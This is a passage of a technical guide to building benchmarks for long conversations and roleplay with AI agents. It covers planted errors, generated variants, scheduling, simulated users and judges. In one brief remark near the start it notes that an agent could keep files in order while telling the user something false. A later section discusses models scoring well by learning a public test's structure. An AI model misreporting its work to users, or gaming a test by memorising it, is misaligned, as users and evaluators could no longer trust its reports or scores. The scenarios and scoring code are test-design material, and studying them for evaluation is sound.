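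To judge completion, Kraishan compared the final state of each task with that of a run without a fault. Two runs without faults matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a plausible wrong value matched 60.4% of the time, so these faults hardly changed the outcome by this measure, even though agents had missed many of them. The measure covers only what the agents did to files, bookings and so on, and an agent could leave these in order while telling the user something false.

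The same can happen in a roleplay. An agent playing a customer may eat the stew without comment and still get through the rest of the meal well. If the final checkpoint covers only the drink, the agent will pass it, and a builder who scores only the ending won't learn that the agent accepted the stew.

#### When the counterpart takes back a false claim

An error can also keep influencing the agent after someone corrects it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a user argued with growing insistence for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman compared the probability the model then assigned to the wrong answer with the probability it assigned in a fresh conversation.

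The experiment tested seven small open models on two sets of questions, giving 14 combinations. After the user admitted being wrong, the model returned to its normal behaviour in only 2 of the 14. When Shnaidman deleted the argument from the conversation, it did so in all 14.

A model counted as recovered only if it met five criteria at once, so some failures were small. After a request to ignore the earlier argument, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 11% on one set of questions, compared with 10% in a fresh conversation. But Qwen2.5-1.5B gave it 73% on the other set, compared with 9%. The conversation included the model's own replies during the argument, and these may have influenced it more than the user's claims did. Larger and newer models may recover better.

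Builders can use the same comparison in a restaurant scene, where the agent plays a customer who ordered the pie. The waiter insists for two turns that the customer ordered the stew, then says, "You're right, that was my mistake." The apology shouldn't name the pie, because that would remind the agent of the answer. Several turns later, the waiter asks which main course to put on the bill. In the control runs, the waiter never makes the false claim. If the agent says "stew" more often after the argument than in the control runs, the withdrawn claim is still affecting it.

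#### What counts as a recovery

The builder has to decide what the agent should do about an error, and defining this too narrowly can make a capable agent look helpless. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) placed users' mistakes at the start of simulated conversations with an airline or a shop. Some users made ambiguous requests, such as referring to "that one" when it could mean several things, and others asked for a service the agent couldn't provide.

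Without extra help, the agents succeeded in almost none of the ambiguous cases and about 20% of the unsupported ones. But success in an ambiguous case required the agent to both meet the user's goal and file an internal error report, so an agent that asked a good question and then solved the problem would still have failed if it filed no report. The researchers had added the reporting tool, and the agents' system instructions didn't explain when to use it. The instructions did mention the right action for unsupported requests, which was to hand the user over to a human.

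Kim and colleagues were mainly testing a remedy called ReIn, in which a second model looks for errors and inserts a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning. ReIn improved results considerably, and by more than putting similar advice in the system instruction did. Testing an agent with such a helper measures both models together, since the helper may detect all the errors.

In one test conversation, a user kept insisting on incorrect information and the agent passed the case to a human. This was arguably sensible, but it counted as a failure because the request was ambiguous and the scoring required a report. In a restaurant roleplay, the equivalent would be a customer asking for the manager after the waiter refuses to take back the stew. Unless the opening instruction rules this out, the test builder should count it as pointing out the error and script a line for the manager.

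## Generating variants and spreading them through a long conversation

With only one restaurant script, an agent may score well because the menu was easy or because its developers had trained it on that script. A program that generates variants makes both explanations less likely. It can also spread the variants through a conversation far longer than anyone would write by hand.

### Templates, seeds and saved files

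A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "Please put [number] [item] on my list." A program fills the gaps at random from prepared lists, starting from a number called a seed that always produces the same choices. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues combine one seed for the whole benchmark with each repetition's number, so the repetitions of a test differ but anyone can regenerate them.

Their shopping-list program first decides whether to add or remove something, then fills a template with an item and a quantity. It removes only what is on the list. An invented variant could look like this:

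| Update | Message | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Please put 2 potatoes on my list." | 2 potatoes |
| 2 | "I need 3 eggs." | 2 potatoes, 3 eggs |
| 3 | "I have bought 1 potato." | 1 potato, 3 eggs |
| 4 | "I need another 2 eggs." | 1 potato, 5 eggs |
| 5 | "Take 1 potato off the list." | 5 eggs |
| 6 | "Please put 1 lemon on my list." | 5 eggs, 1 lemon |

The program updates its own copy of the list as it writes the messages, so it can compute the right answer, which here is five eggs and one lemon. The fourth message includes the word "another" because "I need 2 eggs" could mean two more or two altogether. The real program adds the word whenever the item is already on the list.

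Before accepting a variant, the program should also check that shortcuts give a wrong answer. Here, an agent that ignores removals will still list the potatoes, and one that uses the latest number for each item will say two eggs. If the random choices had produced six additions of six different items, both agents would have passed.

GoodAI's program generates every test before the conversation starts and saves each one as a file that people can read and edit. The files are worth reading because they can contain mistakes. One message asks the agent to add "2 Toothpaste", which a person could correct to "two tubes of toothpaste". In an early version, GoodAI found a duplicated example and a question that asked for the "final step" after step 8. The expected answer was step 10, but most models said step 9.

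Two runs of the same files can produce different conversations. A longer reply from the agent takes up more of the space between two messages, which changes how much padding the program adds and can change which test comes next.

### A flaw in the directions test

In the directions test, each message places a new landmark relative to the previous one. The program chose directions and distances at random without checking whether two landmarks ended up in the same place. In one variant, the steps were 2 km north, 2 km south, 1 km north, 1 km west and 1 km east. This put the third landmark in the same place as the first, and the sixth in the same place as the fourth.

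Castillo-Bolado and colleagues noticed that agents often left out the second move north, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro called the directions strange. The program could have prevented this by storing each landmark's coordinates and choosing again whenever a new landmark had the same coordinates as an earlier one.

It's unclear how much the flaw affected the scores. Most agents passed this variant when the test ran alone. In the mixed runs, they did about as badly on the second variant as on this one, and Castillo-Bolado and colleagues report no such flaw in the second.

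### Conversations written from a plan

Templates make answers easy to verify, but the messages are repetitive and the tests have nothing to do with one another. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, used language models to write more coherent conversations for a benchmark called BEAM. It has 100 conversations, ranging from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. The process has five steps:

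1. People choose the subject areas, and a model proposes topics for them to refine. Each conversation also gets an invented user with a profile, friends, relatives and a timeline.
2. A model writes a plan made up of successive stages, each with dated points. A second pass adds points that create contradictions, updated facts and standing instructions.
3. Another model turns the points into user messages, a few points at a time.
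4. One model plays the assistant and another the user, with a limit on follow-up questions.
5. A model proposes test questions and cites the messages that contain the answers. People reject or correct these questions and keep 20 per conversation.

For the 10-million-token conversations, the models write ten linked plans. Tavakoli and colleagues argue that benchmarks made of unrelated short sessions are too easy because an agent can readily tell the sessions apart. This criticism also partly applies to the LTM Benchmark, although its repeated tests produce similar facts that agents confuse.

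The models may depart from the plan. If the plan moves a wedding to June and a later message says May by accident, a question about the date has two defensible answers. Two annotators gave BEAM's conversations an average of 4.53 out of 5 for coherence. However, they read only about 75 turns from the beginning, middle and end, plus some random ones, while the longest conversations average 7,757 turns.

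None of the four models that Tavakoli and colleagues tested scored above 0.06 out of 1 on resolving contradictions, even in the shortest conversations and with added memory. The problem could be the models or the questions, and having people answer a sample of the questions would help determine which.

*EverMemBench* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added checks during the writing. Language models write group chats for an invented company one day at a time, and software checks that the right people discuss the right task, that they speak in character and that the work is on schedule. If a day fails any check, the model rewrites it. The questions then go through a blind test with language models, a check that each has exactly one answer, and a human audit.

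For a roleplay test, a builder can combine the two methods. Templates supply the facts and the right answers, and a model only rewords the messages, much as in EvolIF. Code can then confirm that every name and number is still in the reworded messages.

### How the scheduler mixes tests

The scheduler program selects which test sends the next message. According to GoodAI, it spaces each test's messages evenly and is meant to fill at least 90% of the chosen memory span without exceeding it. In a name test with five names, for example, the second name comes after 18% of the span and the question after 90%.

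Between messages, a test can wait for three things:

- **Time.** The jokes test leaves 30 to 240 minutes between jokes. The scheduler can move the computer's clock forward to save time, but this works only if the agent reads the same clock.
- **Tokens.** The test waits until the conversation has grown by a certain amount.
- **A percentage.** In the March 2024 version, this was the share of all tests that had finished. Later it was the share of the test's own span.

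Some tests can't overlap. If one test requires the agent to answer only in Spanish from then on, the colours test, which checks for the word "green", would fail an agent that correctly answered "verde". The builder lists incompatible pairs in advance.

If no test is ready to continue, the scheduler sends filler. In GoodAI's filler, the agent receives trivia questions with their answers and has to list the answers. GoodAI chose a small task because agents that only had to listen tended to disengage and later failed questions they should have been able to answer. To save money, the program can write the agent's reply to the filler, assuming the agent would have got it right. Using one test as padding for another also reduces the cost, though the published runs still cost about $7,200.

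The scheduler follows four rules:

1. Incompatible tests never run at the same time.
2. A test keeps sending messages until it ends or has to wait.
3. Resuming a waiting test takes priority over starting a new one.
4. The scheduler moves the clock or sends filler only if it can't resume or start any test.

The invented timetable below mixes a shopping-list test with a restaurant test. A second shopping-list test comes next, but it is incompatible with the first. Each message and its reply take 100 tokens, except the menu, which takes 400.

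| Tokens so far | What the scheduler does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the first shopping-list message; this test now waits until 700 | It is the first test |
| 100 | Sends the restaurant's opening instruction; this test now waits until 400 | No waiting test is ready (rule 3) |
| 200 | Sends 200 tokens of filler | The second shopping list can't start yet (rules 1 and 4) |
| 400 | Sends the waiter's greeting and menu; the restaurant now waits until 1,100 | The restaurant's wait is over (rule 3) |
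| 800 | Sends the second shopping-list message; this test now waits until 1,300 | The shopping list's wait is over (rule 3) |
| 900 | Sends 200 tokens of filler | Neither test is ready (rule 4) |
| 1,100 | Brings the drink and asks for a food order; the restaurant now waits until 1,600 | The restaurant's wait is over (rule 3) |
| 1,200 | Sends 100 tokens of filler | Neither test is ready (rule 4) |
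| 1,300 | Asks for the shopping list, which ends that test | The shopping list's wait is over (rule 3) |
| 1,400 | Starts the second shopping list | The first list is finished, and the restaurant isn't ready (rules 1 and 3) |

Waits are only approximate. The second shopping-list message, for example, arrives 100 tokens late because the menu was long. Two tests that each wait for all the others to finish would also block each other forever, so GoodAI lets the scheduler override percentage waits when necessary.

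### Scores alone and at each memory span

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues ran the same saved tests at five memory spans and also one at a time. Each scenario is worth one point. ChapterBreak's stories are too long for a span of 2,000 tokens, so the 2k scores are out of 10 and all the others are out of 11.

| Agent | Context window | Alone (/11) | 2k (/10) | 32k (/11) | 120k (/11) | 200k (/11) | 500k (/11) |
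|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 66k | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8k | 8.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 128k | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 128k | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200k | 8.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000k | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| GoodAI's agent with Llama 3 70B | 8k | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
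| GoodAI's agent with GPT-4 turbo | 16k | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| GoodAI's agent with Claude 3 Opus | 16k | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

These models are all old, but the pattern is still useful for interpreting this kind of test. Most scores have a standard deviation between half a point and a little over one point, so small differences between columns mean little.

The fairest way to measure the effect of mixing the tests is to leave ChapterBreak out of the scores from when each test was run alone. GPT-4 turbo and Claude 3 Opus had earned no points on ChapterBreak, so removing it doesn't change their totals. With mixing, GPT-4 turbo's score fell from 7.9 to 6.6 out of 10, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 8.3 to 7.8. Mixtral 8x22B's score didn't fall.

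Llama 3 70B's poor result at 2k may have a different cause. Apart from the restaurant's easy first checkpoint, all its points came from the first repetition of a test. This suggests something went wrong once the conversation exceeded the model's small context window, even though the facts it needed were recent. GoodAI's agent used the same model with an external memory and scored 6.9.

The external memory was most useful at 500k, where GoodAI's agent with Llama scored 4.8 and GPT-4 turbo on its own scored 1.0. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues conclude that models with small windows and a memory system match or outperform those with larger windows. The table only partly supports this, because Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored all of GoodAI's agents at every span from 32k up.

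### What else mixing changes

Several things can lower an agent's score in a mixed conversation: the facts are further from the question, the topic keeps changing, the tester has told the agent to forget earlier rounds, and the agent's own replies have accumulated.

#### Distance

A test's memory span can be much longer than the distance between the question and the fact needed to answer it. In the colours test, only the last of three colours counts, and at a span of 120,000 tokens that colour comes roughly 40,000 tokens before the question. GoodAI found that agents solved this test easily even at long spans.

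#### Topic switches

In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested topic switches separately by joining the openings of unrelated conversations. At each user message, the model had to say whether the topic had changed and list the earlier turns that were still relevant (none, at a switch).

In conversations made of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B listed old turns at 88% of the switches, while GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 did so at less than 1%. In casual chats, o3's rate was 31%, but it fell to 18% when a phrase announced the change. Most models were also worse at detecting later switches. Sinha and colleagues asked models to classify messages, so their results don't show how often a missed switch would spoil an answer. The "Waiter:" label in the restaurant test is a cue similar to the phrases that announced a change, and removing it would make the test harder for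 reasons unrelated to memory.

*Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, compares a history of the same task with a history of a different one. Both conditions include earlier conversation, so its presence alone can't explain a difference between them. But earlier examples of the same task can help the model, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm from switching tasks. A third condition with neutral filler would separate that help from the harm.

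#### Commands to forget

Agents sometimes ignored the command to disregard the previous round or applied it to the new information as well. A memory system that searches for similar text may retrieve an old shopping item without the later message that cancelled it.

Later repetitions are also harder than the first because the agent has more to disregard. The builder can avoid these commands by giving each list its own name, such as "the camping list" and "the office list". Comparing this version with the original would show how much the commands matter.

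#### The agent's own replies

An agent that has answered briefly may keep doing so. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports that after a short factual answer, a model also answered briefly when the user asked for a long text. The same request in a new conversation produced a much longer answer. This makes it more plausible that a habit of short confirmations contributed to the thank-yous for the wrong dish.

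*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in real chats. Four models were given either the full conversation or a shortened version. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly. Models therefore seem to need some information from their earlier replies, but rarely the full text.

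A judge model then looked for errors or habits that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies, and found them in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to its earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. For the 96 problems in the three main categories, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 disappeared. This is evidence against length as the cause, but the test partly guaranteed this result, because the unrelated text left GPT-5.2 with no earlier errors to carry over.

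*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it scored the final answers. In its conversations, the user reveals a task in pieces. Replacing every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged" raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100 across 2,973 conversations with five models. In a smaller set, the gain was 6.9 points with the single word and 6.8 when the word was repeated to match the original length, so the gain didn't come from shortening the conversation.

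They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. On average, 58% of these replacements made no difference, but in 64% of the conversations, replacing at least one of the replies improved the result. Each conversation had about six chances to improve, so some of these gains may be due to luck. Still, a few replies probably cause most of the harm.

#### Separating the causes

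A builder can separate these effects by running the restaurant test in five versions with the same menu:

| Version | Rest of the conversation | What a change from the previous version suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | – |
| 2 | Trivia between the waiter's messages | An effect of distance and simple interruptions |
| 3 | Other tests of the same total length, without commands to forget | An effect of more varied topics |
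| 4 | The same tests with commands to forget | An effect of the commands |
| 5 | As in version 4, but with neutral text in place of the agent's replies to the other tests | An effect of the agent's own replies |

### When models train on similar tests

Generated variants protect against memorised answers. With twelve items and three quantities, there are more than two billion ways to make six additions to a shopping list, so a model is unlikely to have seen any particular list before.

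Other tests in the LTM Benchmark offer much less variety. The program chooses from nine jokes, nine quotations and four ChapterBreak stories. The spy test has five messages about the place, five about the time and four about what to bring, which gives 100 combinations. A model could learn the meanings of all fourteen messages from the public code, and would then only have to remember which three it had received, not interpret them. The files from the published runs are public too, so a builder should at least use a new seed.

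A new seed doesn't help if the model has learned the structure of the test. After training on enough restaurant variants, an agent may expect the kitchen to run out of its first choice and the waiter to bring the wrong dish. It could then check every plate without becoming more attentive in other situations.

Developers can also train for mixed conversations in general. *Neurograf v1* describes training models on conversations that switch between tasks, after the developers noticed the short answers. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but a higher score afterwards may reflect either a real improvement or familiarity with the test's format.

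A second test, kept private and given its own templates and a different order of events, can help show whether a model has only learned the public one. The bicycle-shop interview could be the private test if its planted error sometimes came early and sometimes didn't appear at all. If a new model improves on the public restaurant test but not on the private interview, it has probably learned the restaurant test.

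## Playing the other speaker

A builder can run the waiter as a list of fixed lines, as a program that branches on the agent's replies, or as a simulated user that improvises. More freedom lets the waiter respond to more of what the agent says, but makes it harder to give every agent the same test.

| Counterpart | What the builder controls | What can break | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lines | Every word and its timing | A line may not fit the agent's last reply | Writing time, but no model calls for the counterpart |
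| Branching code | Every event and the wording of every line | The code may misread a reply or have no line for it | Writing and testing the branches, plus a model call for most replies |
| Simulated user | The instructions, but not how the model carries them out | The model may give away facts, skip the planted error or leave its role | At least one model call per turn, plus time spent reading transcripts for mistakes |

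### Fixed lines

When the agent plays a waiter, a customer who keeps changing an order can follow a fixed script, as long as the waiter only acknowledges what the customer says. Every agent then receives the same messages, and the test's builder can repeat it exactly a year later.

The script stops making sense when the agent does something reasonable that the builder didn't expect. If the agent, playing the waiter, asks "Still or sparkling?" and the next line is "And a soup, please", the customer seems to ignore the question. The builder can reduce this problem by writing lines that could follow almost any reply, such as "Oh, and make that two soups".

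Fixed lines may also make a test easier. In *TurnFlow*, Chen and colleagues ran the same 200 cases with several kinds of user. The models passed 43.5% of cases when templates stated each fact on schedule, and 36.5% when a simulated user responded to what the models said. The gap may exist because templates never omit a fact or phrase it vaguely, but it is only 14 cases.

The pass rate with recorded user messages was 35.0%, close to the live result. But individual verdicts often changed when the recording came from a conversation with another model. A similar pass rate is therefore weak evidence that recorded messages can replace live ones.

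### Branching code

The pseudocode below is a shortened restaurant test, written like the Python generator functions that GoodAI used. Each `yield` passes an action, such as a message or a wait, to the scheduler. If the action is a message, the `yield` returns the agent's reply.

```python
def restaurant(menu, rng):
    reply = yield send("Waiter: Here is the menu. " + menu.text +
                       " What would you like to drink?")
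    drink = read_order(reply, menu).drink
    if drink is None:
        return 0.0

    yield wait(tokens=2000)
    reply = yield send("Waiter: Your " + drink +
                       ". What would you like to eat?")
    first = read_order(reply, menu).dish
    if first is None:
        return 0.2

    reply = yield send("Waiter: Sorry, we have run out of " + first +
                       ". What can I bring you instead?")
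    order = read_order(reply, menu).dish
    if order is None or order == first:
        return 0.4

    yield wait(tokens=2000)
    others = [d for d in menu.dishes if d not in (first, order)]
    wrong = rng.choice(others)
    reply = yield send("Waiter: Here you are, " + wrong +
                       ". Enjoy your meal.")
    if not noticed_mistake(reply, order, wrong):
        return 0.6

    yield wait(tokens=2000)
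    reply = yield send("Waiter: Sorry about that. Here is your " + order +
                       " and a free drink. What were you having?")
    return 1.0 if names_drink(reply, drink) else 0.8
```

The function `read_order` stands for the order form described earlier, and `noticed_mistake` stands for a second model call. Ordinary code does the rest, so the waiter can't improvise a hint about the drink. The wrong dish can't match either of the agent's choices, so the menu needs at least three dishes. With the same seed and the same orders, the waiter always brings the same wrong dish.

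This version omits the extra lines suggested earlier for customers who ask about a dish. After any such line, the script should return to its main path. With three kinds of reply at each of five steps, this leaves only 15 cases to write, instead of the 3⁵ = 243 routes needed if the story continued differently after each reply.

A builder can test the code with prepared replies before paying for any agent runs. One set of replies could order correctly throughout, another could say "Thank you" every time, and a third could ask a question at every step. These tests quickly reveal crashes and missing branches, but the builder still has to check separately that the language model reads real orders correctly.

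A paused generator exists only in the program's memory, so a crash during a long run loses its place in the meal. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues record every message and every call to the models that interpret replies, so their benchmark can return to its last recorded state.

### How simulated users differ from people

In most research on simulated users, the agent provides the service and the counterpart is the customer, the reverse of the restaurant test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with about three people attempting each task. The tasks came from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent uses tools to make bookings or change orders in a database. GPT-5.2 was the agent in the main comparison.

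The simulators were generally wordier, more polite and more cooperative than the people. The table gives some of the largest differences. UserLM-8B is a model trained specifically to play users.

| Behaviour | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% of turns | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite wording | 15.3% of turns | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% of turns | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
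| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% of turns | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Details such as order numbers | 2.6 per turn | 4.8 per turn (UserLM-8B) |

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the customer volunteers information and doesn't lose patience.

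That is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't vary cooperativeness on its own. The agent's score would also fall if people misread a task and asked for the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues themselves blame poor instruction-following for the low success rates with four specialised simulators, including UserLM-8B. The automatic check was also strict, requiring an exact final state in the database. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful.

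To measure how closely a simulator matches people on one behaviour, the researchers used this formula:

similarity = 200 × smaller rate ÷ (simulator's rate + people's rate)

Equal rates give a score of 100. For GPT-4o's politeness, the score is 200 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. The formula compares averages, so a simulator could score 100 even if all its customers were equally polite while real customers ranged from curt to effusive.

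An overall index combines these behaviour scores with the agent's success rate and customer ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

Asking a simulator to act more like a person can backfire. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write such an instruction for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to those of people, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

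A simulated waiter might be too helpful in a similar way. If it were instructed to bring lamb stew as a planted error, it could add, "I hope I've got that right?", which would make the error easier to catch.

### How much the choice of simulator matters

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. On τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks, GPT-4o's average success rate over three runs was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two other customer models gave rates in between. The tasks may have been in the newer Claude model's training data, so the nine-point difference may not come entirely from how it plays a customer.

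Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark of 516 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent has to ask the user about missing details, impossible requests or actions that need approval. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the score was 39.2%, 41.8% or 44.5%, depending on which of three GPT models played the user. The researchers call this variation minimal because the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

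The two results are closer than they seem. The same calculation for the four simulators in *Lost in Simulation* gives about 3.5 points, and the gaps between the highest and lowest scores are 8.9 and 5.3 points. AppWorld-UL's three simulators also came from one company, so the study may understate how much the choice of simulator matters. In *TurnFlow*, changing the model behind the simulated user moved pass rates by at most 4% on 100 scenarios.

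AppWorld-UL and TurnFlow both restrict their simulated users more than τ-bench does, which may make their scores steadier. But the tasks and agents also differ, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

The restrictions matter because a simulated user that reveals answers too early could raise the score considerably. GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of AppWorld-UL's tasks when the user refused to answer, and 78.1% when its prompt contained all the user's information.

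An agent can have similar average success rates with simulated and human users even when the rates differ widely on particular tasks. Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the shopping tasks. They chose tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. But with people it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in 39.0% of attempts at those it had passed 60% of the time. Across the six levels of difficulty, the weighted average gap between simulated and human success rates was 15.1 points.

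Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers classed tasks as hardest if all five runs failed, and some of those failures may have been bad luck. That can't explain why the gap also varied between groups of people. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so one simulated customer doesn't represent everyone equally well.

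### Faults that quality checks miss

A simulated user can sound realistic and still be unfair. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing quality measures detect such faults. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on products such as web apps and games, and replayed each one twice, once with an ordinary simulated user and once with a simulated user that had a planted fault. A set of measures counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its scores reliably fell.

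The ten faults included stopping early, revealing all the requirements at the start, pursuing a different goal and approving broken work. Two existing sets of measures, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, each detected six of the faults, and a third, VISTA, detected five. None detected a simulator that favoured one agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. When the simulator approved broken work, VISTA's best measure scored the faulty group of replays higher than the normal group about 99% of the time.

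The researchers' own set of measures caught all ten faults. They chose both the faults and the measures, so the set may do less well on faults it wasn't designed for. It detects favouritism by comparing the simulator's ranking of agents with a reference ranking, which in this study came from the reactions of real users. A builder testing a new agent may not have a reference ranking. When favouritism was rare, with 10% of the sampled replays biased, this comparison separated biased groups from normal ones only slightly better than chance.

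As simpler precautions, the builder should never name the agent in the simulator's instructions and should count the simulator's mistakes separately for each agent. If the simulated waiter hints at the wrong dish in eight runs with one agent but only one with another, the two scores aren't comparable. The builder can also plant a fault, for example by telling the waiter to hint in half the runs, to test whether their checks catch it.

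### Making a simulated user more reliable

#### Rules choose the event and a model writes the line

TurnFlow's simulated user works from a scene description. This contains hidden facts, the user's character and an ordered list of aims for the conversation. It also specifies what the agent's final answer must and must not contain. Before each message, the system takes three steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's last reply and records what it means for the current aim, such as a question the agent asked or a constraint it broke.
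2. Fixed rules choose the user's next move, such as correcting the agent, supplying a missing fact or closing the topic.
3. A language model puts that move into words that suit the character.

In one scene, the user starts with a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock and gradually adds barcode scanning, live updates across several locations and demand forecasting. The user then asks for a plan to build everything in a couple of months. Agents can respond differently along the way, but under the scene's aims, the user makes this last request only after the project has grown too large.

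Chen and colleagues compared this system with two simpler ones on 40 scenes. In the first, the simulated user received the whole scene and decided what to reveal. It often ended the conversation early or let a side issue replace the final request. In the second, the simulated user had a set action for each turn, and it sometimes omitted a key fact or gave away the answer. The full system was substantially more faithful to the scene, and three annotators rated its conversations 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness.

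In the restaurant scenario, the first model would record that the customer ordered pie, the code would choose stew, and the second model would write the waiter's line. The waiter could then respond to a remark about the weather without changing what happens next. A misread reply could still spoil the run, as with the order form.

#### Checking a line before sending it

In AppWorld-UL, the model simulating the user has a short list of questions and answers. It first checks whether the agent's question matches one on the list. If so, it gives the listed answer in natural wording. Otherwise, it deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself." The researchers reviewed 312 replies and found only four that were wrong. But building and checking each task took about six hours on average.

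The match limits which answer the user gives, but the finished sentence could still contain an extra hint. A builder can check the wording too. The line that serves the wrong dish should:

- name the stew;
- leave out the pie and the customer's drink;
- not ask whether the order is right;
- contain only the waiter's words.

A text search can check the first two requirements, and a language model can check the others. If the line fails, the program requests a new version, and after a second failure it sends a prepared line. Discarding the run instead could bias the results, because some agents' replies may cause more simulator mistakes than others'.

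#### Labelling the speakers

A simulated user may start playing the agent's part. UserLM-8B sometimes opened a τ-bench conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Relabelling the speakers in the transcript can prevent this.

Luo and Laban store one neutral record of who said what and make a separate copy for each model. The waiter's question "What would you like?" is labeled SELF in the waiter's copy and PARTNER in the customer's. The words and their order are the same in both copies.

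People found no role reversals in the relabelled conversations, but a judge model flagged reversals in 3–24% of them, so a builder should read the flagged transcripts before changing the simulator. Relabelling won't stop a simulated waiter from being too helpful.

### When free simulation is worth it

Free simulation is most useful for finding problems the builder didn't anticipate. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated customers a detailed profile and information from the company's own product pages and records. Their conversations with a sales assistant exposed an average of 38.6 different errors, compared with 29.0 without the profiles, 13.6 without the company's information, and 14.0 in conversations with people. For a shopping agent, the three simulated versions exposed 18.0, 14.4 and 13.0 errors, respectively.

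A language model compiled these lists of errors. In a check against human experts, about a quarter of the errors it listed didn't match the experts' lists, so the totals are probably too high. Still, the large drop without the company's information suggests that a simulated customer needs specific knowledge to ask revealing questions.

A builder can choose between the methods as follows:

- If every line makes sense whatever the agent says, use fixed lines.
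- If the next line depends on the agent's reply and the builder can list the replies that matter, use branching code.
- If there are too many reasonable replies to prepare for, but the builder knows what should happen next, let rules choose the event and a model write the line.
- If the aim is to discover unknown failures, or the counterpart's own decisions are part of what the builder wants to study, use free simulation.

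Once free simulation exposes a failure, the builder can turn it into a scripted test and run it on every new version of the agent.

Comparing agents with a free simulator requires more evidence, so the builder should run all of them with at least two simulators, preferably from different companies. If one agent leads by six points with the first simulator and trails by two with the second, the results don't support choosing either agent. A shift in both scores matters less if the gap between them stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues tested simulators with only one agent, so their nine-point difference doesn't show whether a ranking would change. If the agent will serve real customers, the builder can check whether the ranking holds on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people playing the customer.

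By this rule, the restaurant test should keep its branching code. The waiter needs to remember only a drink and two dishes, and a few extra lines can handle most sensible questions. An improvising waiter would add little to what the test measures and could spoil the planted error with a helpful remark.

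## Judging each reply

A judge, which may be code or a language model, decides whether the customer's last reply was correct, and the waiter's next line depends on that verdict. A wrong verdict can therefore change the rest of the roleplay as well as the score. The judge can mark a correct reply as wrong (a false failure) or a wrong reply as correct (a false pass).

### Three kinds of judge

The table lists the kinds of judge in order of preference. A builder should use the highest one that can do the job.

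| Judge | How it works | Suitable use | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check in code | Compares the reply with known words or numbers | Naming the drink | Rejects a correct answer in unexpected words |
| Model extracts, code decides | A model fills in a form, and code compares it with stored data | Ordering a dish | Acts on a wrong entry in the form |
| Model decides directly | A model reads the reply and a criterion, then answers yes or no | Staying in role | Applies the criterion too loosely or too strictly |

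Code gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can read the rule behind it. An extracted form is less reliable, but a wrong entry shows where the mistake happened. A direct verdict is the hardest to check because the model may return only "true" or "false".

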